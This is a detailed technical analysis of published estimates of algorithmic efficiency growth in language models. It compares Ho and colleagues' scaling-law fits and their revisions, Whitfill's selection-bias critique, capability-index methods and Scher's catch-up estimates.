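In the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, Ho and colleagues replace the parameters N and the training tokens D by effective quantities that grow exponentially with the publication date Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

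N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

The rates a and b describe how quickly algorithms make each parameter and each token more useful. Putting these into the law gives the augmented version:

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

Raising N_eff to the power α multiplies its growth rate by α, so the coefficient that the researchers actually fit is α_year = α × a. Working backwards, a = α_year/α, and in the same way b = β_year/β. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates, and the halving time in years is

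T = ln 2 / (α_year/α + β_year/β).

In the March 2024 preprint, α_year is 0.004 and α is 0.068, so a is 0.06. For data, β_year is 0.036 and β is 0.040, so b is 0.90. The sum of a and b is 0.96, and ln 2 divided by 0.96 is 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. The published median over the bootstrap refits is 8.4 months.

The result is fragile because these coefficients are small. With β at 0.040, doubling the amount of training text shrinks the data term of the loss by only 2.7%, while a year of progress shrinks it by 3.5%. In Ho and colleagues' estimate, a year is therefore worth about 1.3 doublings of the data (3.5 / 2.7). If the true effect of doubling the data were twice as large, the same yearly improvement would be worth half as many doublings.

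Almost all the estimated progress falls on the data side, whereas in vision it fell almost entirely on the compute side. This split is uncertain, because neither α_year nor β_year differs significantly from zero on its own, and when one comes out high in a refit, the other comes out low. Their combined effect on compute varies much less. Anson Ho adds in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain to the parameter side.

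Ho and colleagues compared about 90 variants of the formula by cross-validation, which means leaving out one model, fitting the formula to the rest, and checking how well it predicts the missing score. In their preferred variant, the constants A and B differ between the three text collections, the other coefficients are shared, and the floor E is zero because they could not estimate it reliably from the data. This variant explains about 91% of the variation in held-out scores.

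Several rival variants did nearly as well, with between 88% and 91%, including formulas in which the exponents change over time or differ between transformers and older networks. Such changes would make the gain from better algorithms depend on scale, as the retraining experiments found. This is hard to distinguish from a gain that is equal at every scale using the published record up to 2023.

The estimated gain from the transformer depends heavily on this choice. In one variant of their preprint's model, Ho and colleagues let transformers lower the loss by a fixed proportion. They estimated that this reduction is worth a factor of 7.2 in compute (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7) at 10²⁵ FLOP and 6.6 at 10²² FLOP, so the gain barely depends on scale. They equate it to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Gundlach and colleagues, who let the slopes differ, extrapolated a 352-fold gain from the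 same change at about 10²² FLOP. A formula with a fixed proportion could not have represented a gain that grows strongly with scale, even if one existed.

### Two versions of one estimate

Ho and colleagues revised the preprint for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, later in 2024, and the two versions report different results. They rechecked the dataset, corrected errors, and changed how they combined the variants. The preprint pooled the ten best-performing combinations of formula and fitting constraint, while the conference version used one fit from each formula, which represents disagreement between formulas more fully.

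| Version | Estimate | Halving time | Interval | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Preferred formula | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 (95%) | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Preprint | Ten best fits pooled | 7.8 months | 1.5 to 17.6 (95%) | 2.9 (1.6 to 256) |
| NeurIPS | Preferred formula | 6.1 months | 3.3 to 11.3 (90%) | 3.9 (2.1 to 12) |
| NeurIPS | Preferred formula | 6.1 months | 2.4 to 14.8 (95%) | 3.9 (1.8 to 32) |
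| NeurIPS | Across formulas | 7.5 months | 1.7 to 22.5 (90%) | 3.0 (1.4 to 133) |
| NeurIPS | Across formulas | 7.5 months | 0.9 to 24.6 (95%) | 3.0 (1.4 to over 10,000) |

The conference version labels its intervals inconsistently. The main text gives 1.7 to 22.5 months as a 95% interval, but the abstract gives around 2 to 22 months as a 90% interval, an appendix also uses 90%, and a footnote gives a wider 95% interval of 0.9 to 24.6 months. The 95% label in the main text is almost certainly a mistake. Ho and colleagues doubt the extremely fast ends of these ranges and say they report them for transparency.

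Most of the drop from 8.4 to 6.1 months comes from a small change in one coefficient. Between the versions, β fell by a quarter, from 0.040 to 0.030, while β_year rose only from 0.036 to 0.038. Together, these changes raised the estimated growth rate by more than a third.

Most later publications use the older numbers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for growth of roughly 2 to 6 times a year, which matches the preprint's range. Epoch AI's summary of Ho and colleagues' research still gives 5 to 14 months. The February 2026 essay uses the revised numbers. Its table lists growth of 3 times a year with a range of 1.5 to 64, which is the range of 2 to 22 months converted to annual factors, though the table labels it 95%.

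The revision weakens the case for a later acceleration. An estimate of 6 times a year is near the top of the preprint's 95% range for the preferred formula, but well inside even the conference version's 90% range. The central value of 3.9 is also closer to 6 than to the 1.7 from the image-classifier experiments.

Vision and language differ much less when both are measured by statistical fits. Over nearly the same years, the fits show efficiency growing 2.5 times a year for image classifiers and 2.7 or 3.9 times a year for language models, and the interval for vision contains both language figures. The increase from 1.7 for vision to about 3 for language may therefore reflect the change from retraining models to fitting curves more than a difference between fields or periods.

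### The 22,000-fold gain

In the paper's best-known estimate, Ho and colleagues calculate that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 improved performance by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. That averages 3.0 times a year over nine years. They start in 2014 because the earliest model in their data with known training compute dates from that year.

Writers often attach the figure to 2012–2023, the span of the whole dataset, which lowers the implied rate to 2.5 times a year. This also makes the gap between the statistical estimate and the retraining results look smaller. Gundlach and colleagues' total of about 3,360-fold covers eleven years. At 3.0 times a year, the statistical estimate for those eleven years would be about 200,000-fold, or 60 times as large, while the usual comparison gives a factor of 6.5. Annual rates are safer to compare. The extrapolated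 experiments give 2.1 times a year, and the fits give about 3.

The 22,000-fold total is extrapolated from the halving time. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset shows no gain that large, or even of 10,000-fold, between two actual models. The total also depends heavily on the halving time used. Over nine years, the two versions' preferred halving times give totals that differ by a factor of almost 30: about 7,400-fold at 8.4 months and over 200,000-fold at 6.1 months.

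### Sensitivity to the data

The estimated halving time depends on what counts as training data, which is not settled. Ho and colleagues count the tokens in the dataset, which gives 6.1 months. Some developers train on the same text many times, in a few cases between 100 and 1,000 times, so one could just as well count every token the model sees during training. That definition gives 3.0 months, with a 95% range of 0.9 to 22 months. Counting repeated tokens at a discount gives 3.4 months. Where papers did not state the number of passes, the researchers also tried assuming a single pass. This raised the discounted estimate to 5.8 months but lowered the undiscounted one to 1.7 months, with a range that includes negative values and so is compatible with no progress.

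Experiments show that repeated text soon stops helping, which is a good reason to distrust the undiscounted count. But the two discounted estimates, which differ only in how they handle missing information, correspond to annual factors of 11.5 and 4.2. That gap is larger than any acceleration one would hope to detect between two periods.

Changes in how researchers score models add further noise. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress reduces perplexity by around 10%. Switching from whole words to word fragments as tokens can reduce it by 30% in an otherwise unchanged network. Undoing some of WikiText's formatting quirks reduced it by 10% in one case. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, without increasing the total amount of data, reduced its WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59. Random changes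 of this kind would only widen the interval. But the switch to word fragments happened around the time of the first GPT models, and Ho and colleagues note that it may exaggerate progress at that point.

Context length, the amount of preceding text a model can use, also grew over the period. The researchers roughly calculate that longer contexts lowered the loss each year by 10% to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did. They reasonably regard the ability to use long contexts as partly an algorithmic achievement, but counting only the saving in training compute at a fixed context length would give a lower figure.

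Other checks changed the result less. Around 13% of the models had trained on both the training and test portions of the texts used to score them. Restricting the fit to models that had seen only the training portion gave 5.7 months. Correcting for vocabulary size gave 5.5 months, and allowing for similarities between models from the same paper gave 4.5 months. These variants use the same records and nearly the same formula, so their agreement is not evidence against errors they share.

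As a check that does not use the formula, Ho and colleagues picked models that matched the perplexity of an earlier one and compared how much compute each had needed. In the conference version, the compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a large transformer from 2019, halved every 11.7 months, and the compute needed to match ALiBi, a later model, halved every 16.6 months. These are annual factors of 2.0 and 1.7, well below the 3.9 from the preferred formula and close to what Hernandez and Brown found for images. The preprint gave 14.9 months for Megatron-LM but 5.9 and 6.9 months for two other targets. The researchers did not rely on these estimates because each is based on only a few models. Still, the slow results come from 2019 onwards and show no sign of faster progress in the later years.

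### Whitfill's objection

The augmented law assumes that all models published on the same day have the same software quality. Parker Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this is hard to believe, since some laboratories have better algorithms than others in the same year. Random differences in quality would not bias the estimate. But a laboratory sees how good its algorithms are, for instance in small experiments, before it decides how much compute and data to use for a large run. Unmeasured quality may therefore be correlated with size, and the fit would then confuse their effects, a problem economists call selection bias.

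If the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the most data, loss falls steeply as datasets grow, partly because of the data and partly because the larger runs use better algorithms. The fit does not include data on the algorithms, so it attributes the whole fall to dataset size and overestimates the exponent β. This overstates how much each doubling of data reduces loss, so a year of algorithmic progress appears equivalent to fewer doublings and the estimated growth rate is too low.

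The published rate would be too high only if models with better algorithms tended to be trained on less data. Whitfill suggests this could happen because a laboratory with much better algorithms can release the leading model after a modest training run, and has no reason to spend more if it only wants to lead. If instead the richest laboratories are also the most skilled, as is commonly assumed, Ho and colleagues underestimated progress. Whitfill doesn't claim to know which case is closer to the truth.

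Whitfill estimated the size of the effect by running simulations with the real publication dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study. He set the true growth rate of data efficiency at 45% a year. When hidden quality had a correlation of 0.5 with dataset size, the fit returned 16.5% a year. With a correlation of −0.5, it returned 93%, which implies a halving time of about 9 months instead of the true 18. The results depend on how much quality varies between laboratories, which Whitfill had to assume, and he advises against taking the exact magnitudes seriously.

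His most quoted number comes from a different comparison. β is around 0.37 in experiments that hold the algorithms fixed and around 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The estimated growth rate is β_year divided by β, so replacing 0.04 with 0.37 divides that rate, though not the annual factor, by about nine. The halving time would rise from 8.4 months to more than six years, and efficiency would grow by a factor of only about 1.1 a year.

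Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and says the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. His equations imply that selection cannot explain most of the difference. Selection strong enough to lower β from 0.37 to 0.04 would also raise the fitted β_year, and raise it more the faster datasets grew. If datasets grew by more than about 12% a year, the true β_year would have to be negative, meaning that algorithms had been getting worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts training dataset growth at 2.5 times a year.

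Ho and colleagues noticed the low exponent and attribute it to the range of their data. About 80% of the models with known compute lie between roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, where scaling laws with very different exponents predict similar slopes. The missing floor could also explain it, because a curve that can fall to zero needs a small exponent to approximate one that levels off. The researchers tested a version with a floor and got similar exponents and a halving time of 5.4 months, but the fitted floor for WikiText-103 was about zero, so the test hardly differed from the original. Gundlach and colleagues used a floor of 1.9 when fitting their own experiments on other text.

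The ninefold correction is therefore best read as an outer bound on a bias whose direction is unknown. Ho repeats it in his February 2026 essay and calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks growth of several times a year is likely, because different approaches point to it. That defence is weaker than it seems, since most of those approaches also use published models, and Whitfill's argument applies to nearly all of them. Whitfill also found an error in the code for the 2024 study, but Epoch AI says it did not change the numbers very much.

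Whitfill would address the problem by assigning compute or algorithms at random in experiments, or by finding cases in which a laboratory's compute changed for reasons unrelated to the quality of the algorithms. In a November 2025 piece for Epoch AI's newsletter, he and Ho called for more experiments.

A constant bias would distort every period equally, so early and late rates could still be compared. But the relation between skill and spending may well have changed. If the most skilled groups once also ran the largest training runs, and some of them later competed with efficient models on smaller budgets, the bias would have gone from understating progress to overstating it. The measured rate would then have risen even if the real rate had not changed.

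## Tests for a change of rate within the data to 2023

Rates from different studies can differ because of the benchmark, dataset or method as well as the period. Ho and colleagues avoided this problem in 2024 by testing whether their own formula and data gave different halving times for earlier and later years.

### Moving the cutoff from 2016 to 2020

The preferred formula assumes one rate of progress for the whole period. To test for a change, Ho and colleagues added a dummy variable that is 0 for models published before a chosen year and 1 for later ones. This lets the halving time differ before and after the cutoff. They ran the test with cutoffs at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020.

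At all five cutoffs, the median halving time was shorter in the later period. The difference was very pronounced at 2017 and usually marginal at the other cutoffs. Ho and colleagues published the halving times only as a chart. They see no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but they warn that the test is under-powered, meaning it could easily miss a smaller change. They kept this assessment in the conference version, after correcting the dataset.

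The five results point in the same direction, but they are weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because all five fits use the same models. Moving the cutoff by a year only changes which side of it that year's models fall on. If the later models look good by chance, that will probably affect several of the comparisons.

### Why 2017 stands out

Ho and colleagues describe their data as relatively sparse before 2017. With the cutoff at 2017, the earlier halving time depends on a small number of models, so a few unusual results can change it a lot.

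If the pace had really changed at the start of 2017, the neighbouring cutoffs should show it too. Suppose efficiency doubled every 24 months until the end of 2016 and every 8 months from then until the end of 2023. Simple averages would give these halving times:

| Cutoff (start of year) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 24 months | 8.7 months |
| 2017 | 24 months | 8 months |
| 2018 | 18 months | 8 months |
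| 2019 | 15.3 months | 8 months |
| 2020 | 13.7 months | 8 months |

If the pace had changed lastingly, the gap in growth rates between the earlier and later periods would be almost as large when the data are split at 2016 as at 2017. Ho and colleagues found a pronounced gap only at 2017. Noise could hide a real gap at 2016, because that split leaves the least data in the earlier period. Still, the pattern looks more like chance variation among the few early models than a lasting change of pace.

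The introduction of the transformer in 2017 does not explain why the result changes so much between the 2017 and 2018 cutoffs. The earliest decoder-only transformer in the dataset, the type used in the GPT models, is from 2018, so nearly all the transformers probably fall in the later period with either cutoff. Moving the cutoff mainly reassigns models published in 2017, most of which were presumably recurrent networks.

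The transformer could explain why the later period looks slightly faster at the early cutoffs. In the conference version, Ho and colleagues estimate the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 9.6 (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5), or about 3.3 doublings, for a training budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. If efficiency otherwise doubled every 8 months, one jump of this size would shorten the average doubling time for 2017–2023 to 6.1 months.

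With the cutoff at 2019 or 2020, much of that jump should fall in the earlier period and make it look faster. The later period was still slightly faster, which is weak evidence for a real speed-up. But if researchers adopted transformers gradually, part of the gain would also appear after 2020. The later period also includes the Chinchilla correction of 2022, which improved the balance between model size and training data. Ho and colleagues' revised estimate of its gain is 1.25-fold at the scale of GPT-2 and 1.6-fold at the scale of PaLM, a much larger Google model. A 1.6-fold gain would shorten an 8-month halving time for 2020–2023 to 7.2 months.

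### Models other than transformers

Ho and colleagues also fitted the formula to the non-transformers alone, which roughly halved the data. In the preprint, their central estimate of the halving time for these models was 8.8 months, close to the 8.4 months for all models. The 95% interval runs from −30.6 to 34.8 months, which is too wide to show whether efficiency grew just as fast without the transformer.

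A negative halving time means algorithms are getting worse. At −30.6 months, the compute needed for the same performance doubles every 30.6 months, an increase of about 31% a year.

The interval is hard to interpret because the halving time is ln 2 divided by the growth rate. As the growth rate falls towards zero, the halving time grows without limit, and when the growth rate is just below zero, the halving time is a very large negative number. A halving time of zero would mean infinitely fast progress. Read literally, the interval therefore includes infinitely fast progress but excludes the possibility of no progress. In annual factors, it covers everything above 1.27 and everything below 0.76.

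The interval suggests that some bootstrap refits showed efficiency rising and others showed it falling, since at least 2.5% of them gave a negative halving time. Ho and colleagues call the estimates extremely noisy, and the conference version no longer gives a central value. The match between 8.8 and 8.4 months is therefore very weak evidence of a constant rate.

### Scaling exponents that change over time

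In the preferred formula, a year of progress gives the same gain at every scale. To allow for gains that grow with training compute, Ho and colleagues let the exponents change with the year Y:

α(Y) = α + α_rate × log Y and β(Y) = β + β_rate × log Y

In one variant, all algorithmic progress had to come through changes in the exponents. Its mean squared error on held-out models, the average squared gap between predicted and actual loss, was about 0.063. That was no better than formulas with no algorithmic progress, and worse than the preferred formula's 0.049. Another variant combined changing exponents with the usual kind of progress, and the usual kind accounted for most of the gain. The exponents' fitted rates of change were only about 0.001 to 0.01, and the researchers concluded that the effect was negligible.

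That conclusion may be too strong, depending on how they entered the year. If Y is the calendar year itself, log Y rises by only about 0.005 between 2012 and 2023, so a coefficient of 0.01 would change an exponent by 0.00005. A change large enough to matter would need a much bigger coefficient, which most of their fitting settings penalised.

A third variant gave transformers and older networks separate exponents. In the preprint, it predicted slightly worse than the preferred formula, with an error of 0.050 against 0.049. After the data corrections, Ho and colleagues report a lower error for separate exponents (0.044) than for the preferred formula (0.047), although they still describe the preferred formula as better in the text. The difference is small, but it is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' retraining experiments, in which transformers improved more steeply with compute than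 LSTMs.

### The falling share credited to algorithms

Ho and colleagues also estimated how much of the improvement from one well-known model to another came from algorithms and how much from larger models and datasets. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory that adds the causes one at a time in every possible order and averages each cause's contribution across those orders.

By this measure, the share credited to algorithms fell over time. In the conference version, Ho and colleagues attribute to algorithms 44% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, 18% of the improvement from that LSTM to a 2018 transformer, and 7% from that transformer to GPT-3. They also cite a similar shift towards compute in a vision study by Erdil and Besiroglu, who assumed a constant rate of algorithmic progress.

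These percentages cannot show that algorithmic progress slowed. The researchers calculated them from their preferred formula, which assumes that efficiency grows at the same rate throughout. The algorithmic share fell because model and dataset sizes accounted for more of the improvement between the later pairs. For example, if efficiency and training compute both triple every year, each contributes half of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. If compute starts growing ninefold a year, the algorithmic share drops to a third, even though efficiency still triples.

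Ho and colleagues date the acceleration in compute to around 2018. In their chart, compute rises sharply in 2018–2019 and then returns to its earlier growth rate. As further support, they report that compute grew by an average of 9% a year from the 2018 transformer to GPT-3, compared with 2% a year from the 2012 network to GPT-2. These percentages are far too small to describe compute itself, which they say doubled about every six months. The percentages may refer to the logarithm of compute.

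The researchers also considered whether the share fell because the transformer was so important that later inventions mattered less, or because innovation slowed generally. They found these explanations less convincing because the cutoff test showed no clear slowdown after the start of 2018 and, if anything, a slight speed-up. Their preferred explanation, which Tamay Besiroglu gave in a 2024 MIT CSAIL article, is that algorithmic progress "has remained at a roughly constant rate" while compute grew substantially.

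The cutoff test supports this view only weakly. It makes a large slowdown after 2018 less likely, but it can miss a modest change in either direction.

### How large a change could go unnoticed

A rough calculation shows that the test can detect only a very large change of rate. The preprint's halving time of 8.4 months equals 1.4 doublings per year, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 2.7, so the margin of error is about 0.9 on either side. If the data are spread evenly over the period and a researcher splits them in the middle, the difference between the two slopes has four times the standard error of a single slope through all the data. The margin for a change of rate would then be about 3.7 doublings per year, so the annual growth factor would have to rise about 13-fold for the test to detect the change clearly.

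This exaggerates the problem, because part of the uncertainty comes from scaling exponents that both periods share. But even with half that margin, the test could miss a rise in the annual factor from 3 to 10 (1.7 more doublings a year), which is about the size of the change in later claims of acceleration. The uneven spread of the data also makes a change harder to detect.

A speed-up caused by larger training runs would be harder to detect. The exponents fitted by Gundlach and colleagues imply that raising compute growth from twofold to 4.1-fold a year would add only about a third of a doubling a year to the transformer's efficiency growth relative to the LSTM. The surge in compute around 2018 could therefore have sped up efficiency growth without visibly affecting the test result.

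With the 2020 cutoff, the test produces a separate halving time for 2020–2023. But Ho and colleagues warn that their approach is unsuited to fine-grained changes and cannot give reliable rates for shorter periods. A single cutoff could also miss a speed-up followed by a slowdown within the same period. The data end in 2023, before the first reasoning models and the faster rise in capability scores that began in 2024.

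## Estimates from capability scores and training compute since 2023

The 2024 language-model study measured performance by loss on standard collections of text, and its data end in 2023. Researchers who study newer models instead use benchmark scores, usually the share of questions or tasks that a model gets right. Developers publish these scores for almost every major model, and loss on Wikipedia articles is a poor guide to the abilities of a chatbot further trained to answer questions, write code or reason at length.

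Using capability scores changes what the annual factor measures. A benchmark score reflects gains from post-training, training on similar questions, and the amount of reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The compute figures in these studies cover little beyond pre-training, so if a developer spends more compute after pre-training or on each answer, the higher score appears as a gain in training efficiency.

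### One score from 38 benchmarks

No single benchmark covers many years of progress. GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much better. The reasoning models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

In their 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues joined many benchmarks into one scale. They assumed that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

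score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ is the logistic function, C_m the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took both tests.

The researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same method with different units.

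A single capability score cannot describe a model fully. Claude models, for example, do better on a coding benchmark than their capability scores predict, and worse on a test of recognising places from images. But for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explains 81% of the variation on average, which is good enough for following a trend.

### From capability to compute

To turn capability into an efficiency rate, Ho and colleagues used the equation

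C = k log F + b

where F is training compute, log is the natural logarithm, and k measures how much capability extra compute buys. The remaining term, b, stands for the quality of a model's algorithms and data. Better algorithms raise b, so a model reaches the same C with less F.

Newer models tend to have both more training compute and better algorithms, which makes k hard to estimate from the whole record. The researchers therefore looked at model families in which the developer varied model size but kept the training recipe the same. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability.

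With k fixed, they could calculate b for every model with a known amount of training compute. Among the most capable models at each date, leaving out distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

A rougher calculation shows how much this depends on k. If k is 0.168, a rise of 0.55 units a year requires effective compute to grow by a factor of exp(0.55/0.168), or about 26, each year. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models grows by a factor of 4 to 5 a year. Dividing 26 by 4.5 leaves a factor of about 6 for algorithms and data. If k is 0.12, the LLaMA 3.1 value, effective compute must grow 98-fold a year, which leaves a factor of about 22.

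The published results by family show the same pattern. The researchers use each family only to get the value of k, which they then apply to leading models from all developers.

| Family used for k | k | Yearly rise in b | Annual factor, most capable models | Annual factor, most efficient models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 (2 to 10) | 8 (6 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 (1 to 10) | 4 (3 to 6) |
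| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 (7 to 50) | 30 (20 to 40) |

The overall range of 1 to 50 runs from the lowest bound of these intervals to the highest. Each interval reflects the scatter of b around its trend but not the uncertainty in k, which is estimated from only four models.

Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result and cannot explain why its k is so low, but they kept it because they had no strong reason to drop it. The other two families give growth of 4 and 5 times a year, not much more than the 3.9 from the revised 2024 study. Much of the apparent increase to 6 therefore comes from the four LLaMA 3.1 models.

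The last column of the table covers a different set of models, those with the highest b at each date. A small model can set an efficiency record without being among the most capable. The central estimate for these models is 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40. The AlexNet series also tracked efficiency records, so this estimate is the more comparable one to the 1.7 for image classifiers. But underestimating a model's compute will also make it look like an efficiency record, which can distort the trend.

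The equation assumes, as the 2024 study did, that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues did not have enough frontier models at different scales to test this.

They tested whether developers had inflated their scores by training towards popular benchmarks. Among benchmarks created since 2024, models appeared 0.12 units more capable on those that leading labs report than on the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. If it were real, it would be equivalent to using about twice as much compute. If it had also built up over two years, removing it would lower the annual factor from 6 to about 4.

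### Other routes through the same scores

An appendix to the paper gives several alternative estimates, which range more widely than the main result suggests.

| Approach | Annual factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from all models, most capable models | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| k from all models, most efficient models | 3.5 | 2.6 to 4.8 |
| Main approach with distilled models included | 5 | 2 to 40 |
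| Main approach, most capable models | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Main approach, most efficient models | 9 | 3 to 40 |
| Matching models of similar capability | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| Regression on compute and release date | 20 | 7 to 40 |

The ranges for k from all models and for the regression are 95% intervals, while the others show the spread across families or groups of models.

The lowest and highest central estimates come from similar calculations. For the lowest, Ho and colleagues plotted capability against compute for all models, ignoring release dates, which gave a k of 0.22. This method attributes some of the gains from better algorithms to compute, and the researchers acknowledge that it biases the efficiency rate downwards. For the highest, they fitted capability to compute and release date together. This attributes to release date much of the gain that the first method attributed to compute,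 and the results imply a k of only about 0.12. Compute and release date rise together so closely that the regression cannot reliably separate their effects, a problem that also affects the 2024 scaling law.

The matching approach does not use k. The researchers sorted models into capability bands 0.3 units wide. In each band, they took the first model whose training compute was known, then each later model that used less compute than all the ones before it. The estimated fall in compute was 400-fold a year in the band from 1.2 to 1.5 and 2-fold a year in the band from 2.0 to 2.3. They accepted trend lines based on as few as three models.

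They also reversed the exercise, holding compute roughly constant and measuring how much capability rose. The results ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. With k at 0.168, that median corresponds to an efficiency gain of about 11 times a year, in line with the 10 times a year estimated by matching.

Capability scores rose faster after April 2024 than before, but Ho and colleagues published only one efficiency rate from each approach for the whole period. Their estimates therefore average over any change in the pace of efficiency growth.

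### The least compute at each level

Aaron Scher's estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), relies entirely on the matching approach. MIRI is a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. For models released between 2023 and 2025, Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.

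For each level of the index, he found the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that level. He then averaged the slopes, giving more weight to those he trusted more, and got a rate of about 60 times a year. The median slope gives 16 times a year, a halving time of 2.9 months.

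Scher calls this catch-up progress because it measures how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after a model first reaches it. Catch-up progress can be faster than progress at the frontier because later developers know the result is possible and can train on text written by the first model. Hernandez and Brown, writing before developers commonly trained language models on one another's output, suspected that efficiency in earlier systems often improved faster before a capability first appeared.

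Most of the lines pass through very few models:

| Index level | Models on the line | Period | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 16 |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70 |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 11 |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210 |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17 |
| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26 |
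| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 16 |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000 |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2 |
| 55 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 11 |
| 60 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 6 |

The compute needed to train a model to a given capability almost certainly did not fall 30,000-fold in a year. Scher traces part of the overestimate to xAI's Grok 3, the first model with a known compute figure to pass level 45. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the same level with far less estimated compute. The companies had developed their models in parallel, so the gap reflects a difference between developers rather than a week of progress.

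Ho and colleagues warn about the method with a more extreme example. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would grow by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

Scher gave no weight to the three levels with only two models each, but he included level 45 in the weighted mean. Without level 45, the mean falls from 57× a year to about 25×. The median is the safer of his two figures because such outliers barely affect it.

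He also tested each line by removing one model at a time. At level 20, the annual factor varied between about 8 and 33. At level 10, where the line has three models, it varied between 1.2 and 10 million. The levels are also not independent, since one efficient model can lower the line at many of them. GPT-4, for example, is the starting point for levels 5, 10, 15 and 20.

### Outliers, distilled models and missing models

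Soon after Scher published these results, a critic argued that they depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, two models widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for less efficient methods. Comparing the next model with either of these would exaggerate the efficiency gain. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted mean fell to 44× a year and the median stayed at 16×. The critic then withdrew the claim that these models drove the result.

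The wider complaint is still valid, since a sound method should not produce slopes anywhere from 1.2 to 30,000 when the data change slightly. Scher does not defend the particular numbers, but he argues that most of the slopes are well above 3 times a year, so the older estimate of 3 is probably too low for recent models. The critic agreed that 3 was too low for catch-up progress.

Scher and the critic disagreed less about the missing models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rarely disclose training compute, and Scher left out models without a good estimate. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and perhaps with less compute. Including it could have removed Grok 3 from the line and made the slope at that level less steep. The critic still expected such omissions to bias the overall rate down more often than up.

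Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models from their main estimate because the teacher model's compute is not counted. Scher includes them because anyone who wants to match an old result can use existing models to do so. Including them makes sense for estimating how soon a small group could train a dangerous model. But as a measure of research productivity, it treats compute that someone else has already used as an improvement in algorithms. Adding distilled models changed Ho and colleagues' central estimate only from 6 to 5, though they caution that developers often do not disclose which models they distilled.

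Reasoning models create a similar problem because they use more compute to answer. Scher checked his result on two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about an eleventh of the training compute, equivalent to a nearly 50-fold efficiency gain per year. But the newer model generated about seven times as many tokens to complete the index, and Scher estimates that running it cost around eleven times as much. The versions without post-training were close in ability, so a large saving in training compute remains even without the long reasoning.

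Matching is the only approach that researchers have applied to both periods. In the 2024 study, it gave efficiency growth of 1.7 and 2.0 times a year in the final version, and up to 4.1 in the preprint. Scher's medians for recent models are 10 and 16 times a year. This is better evidence of a speed-up than comparing 3 with 60, because the two studies use nearly the same procedure. However, the earlier study used loss and left out distilled models, while Scher's uses benchmark scores and includes them. There is no sign of acceleration within Scher's period, as the median is still about 17 when the data start in July 2024 instead of March 2023.

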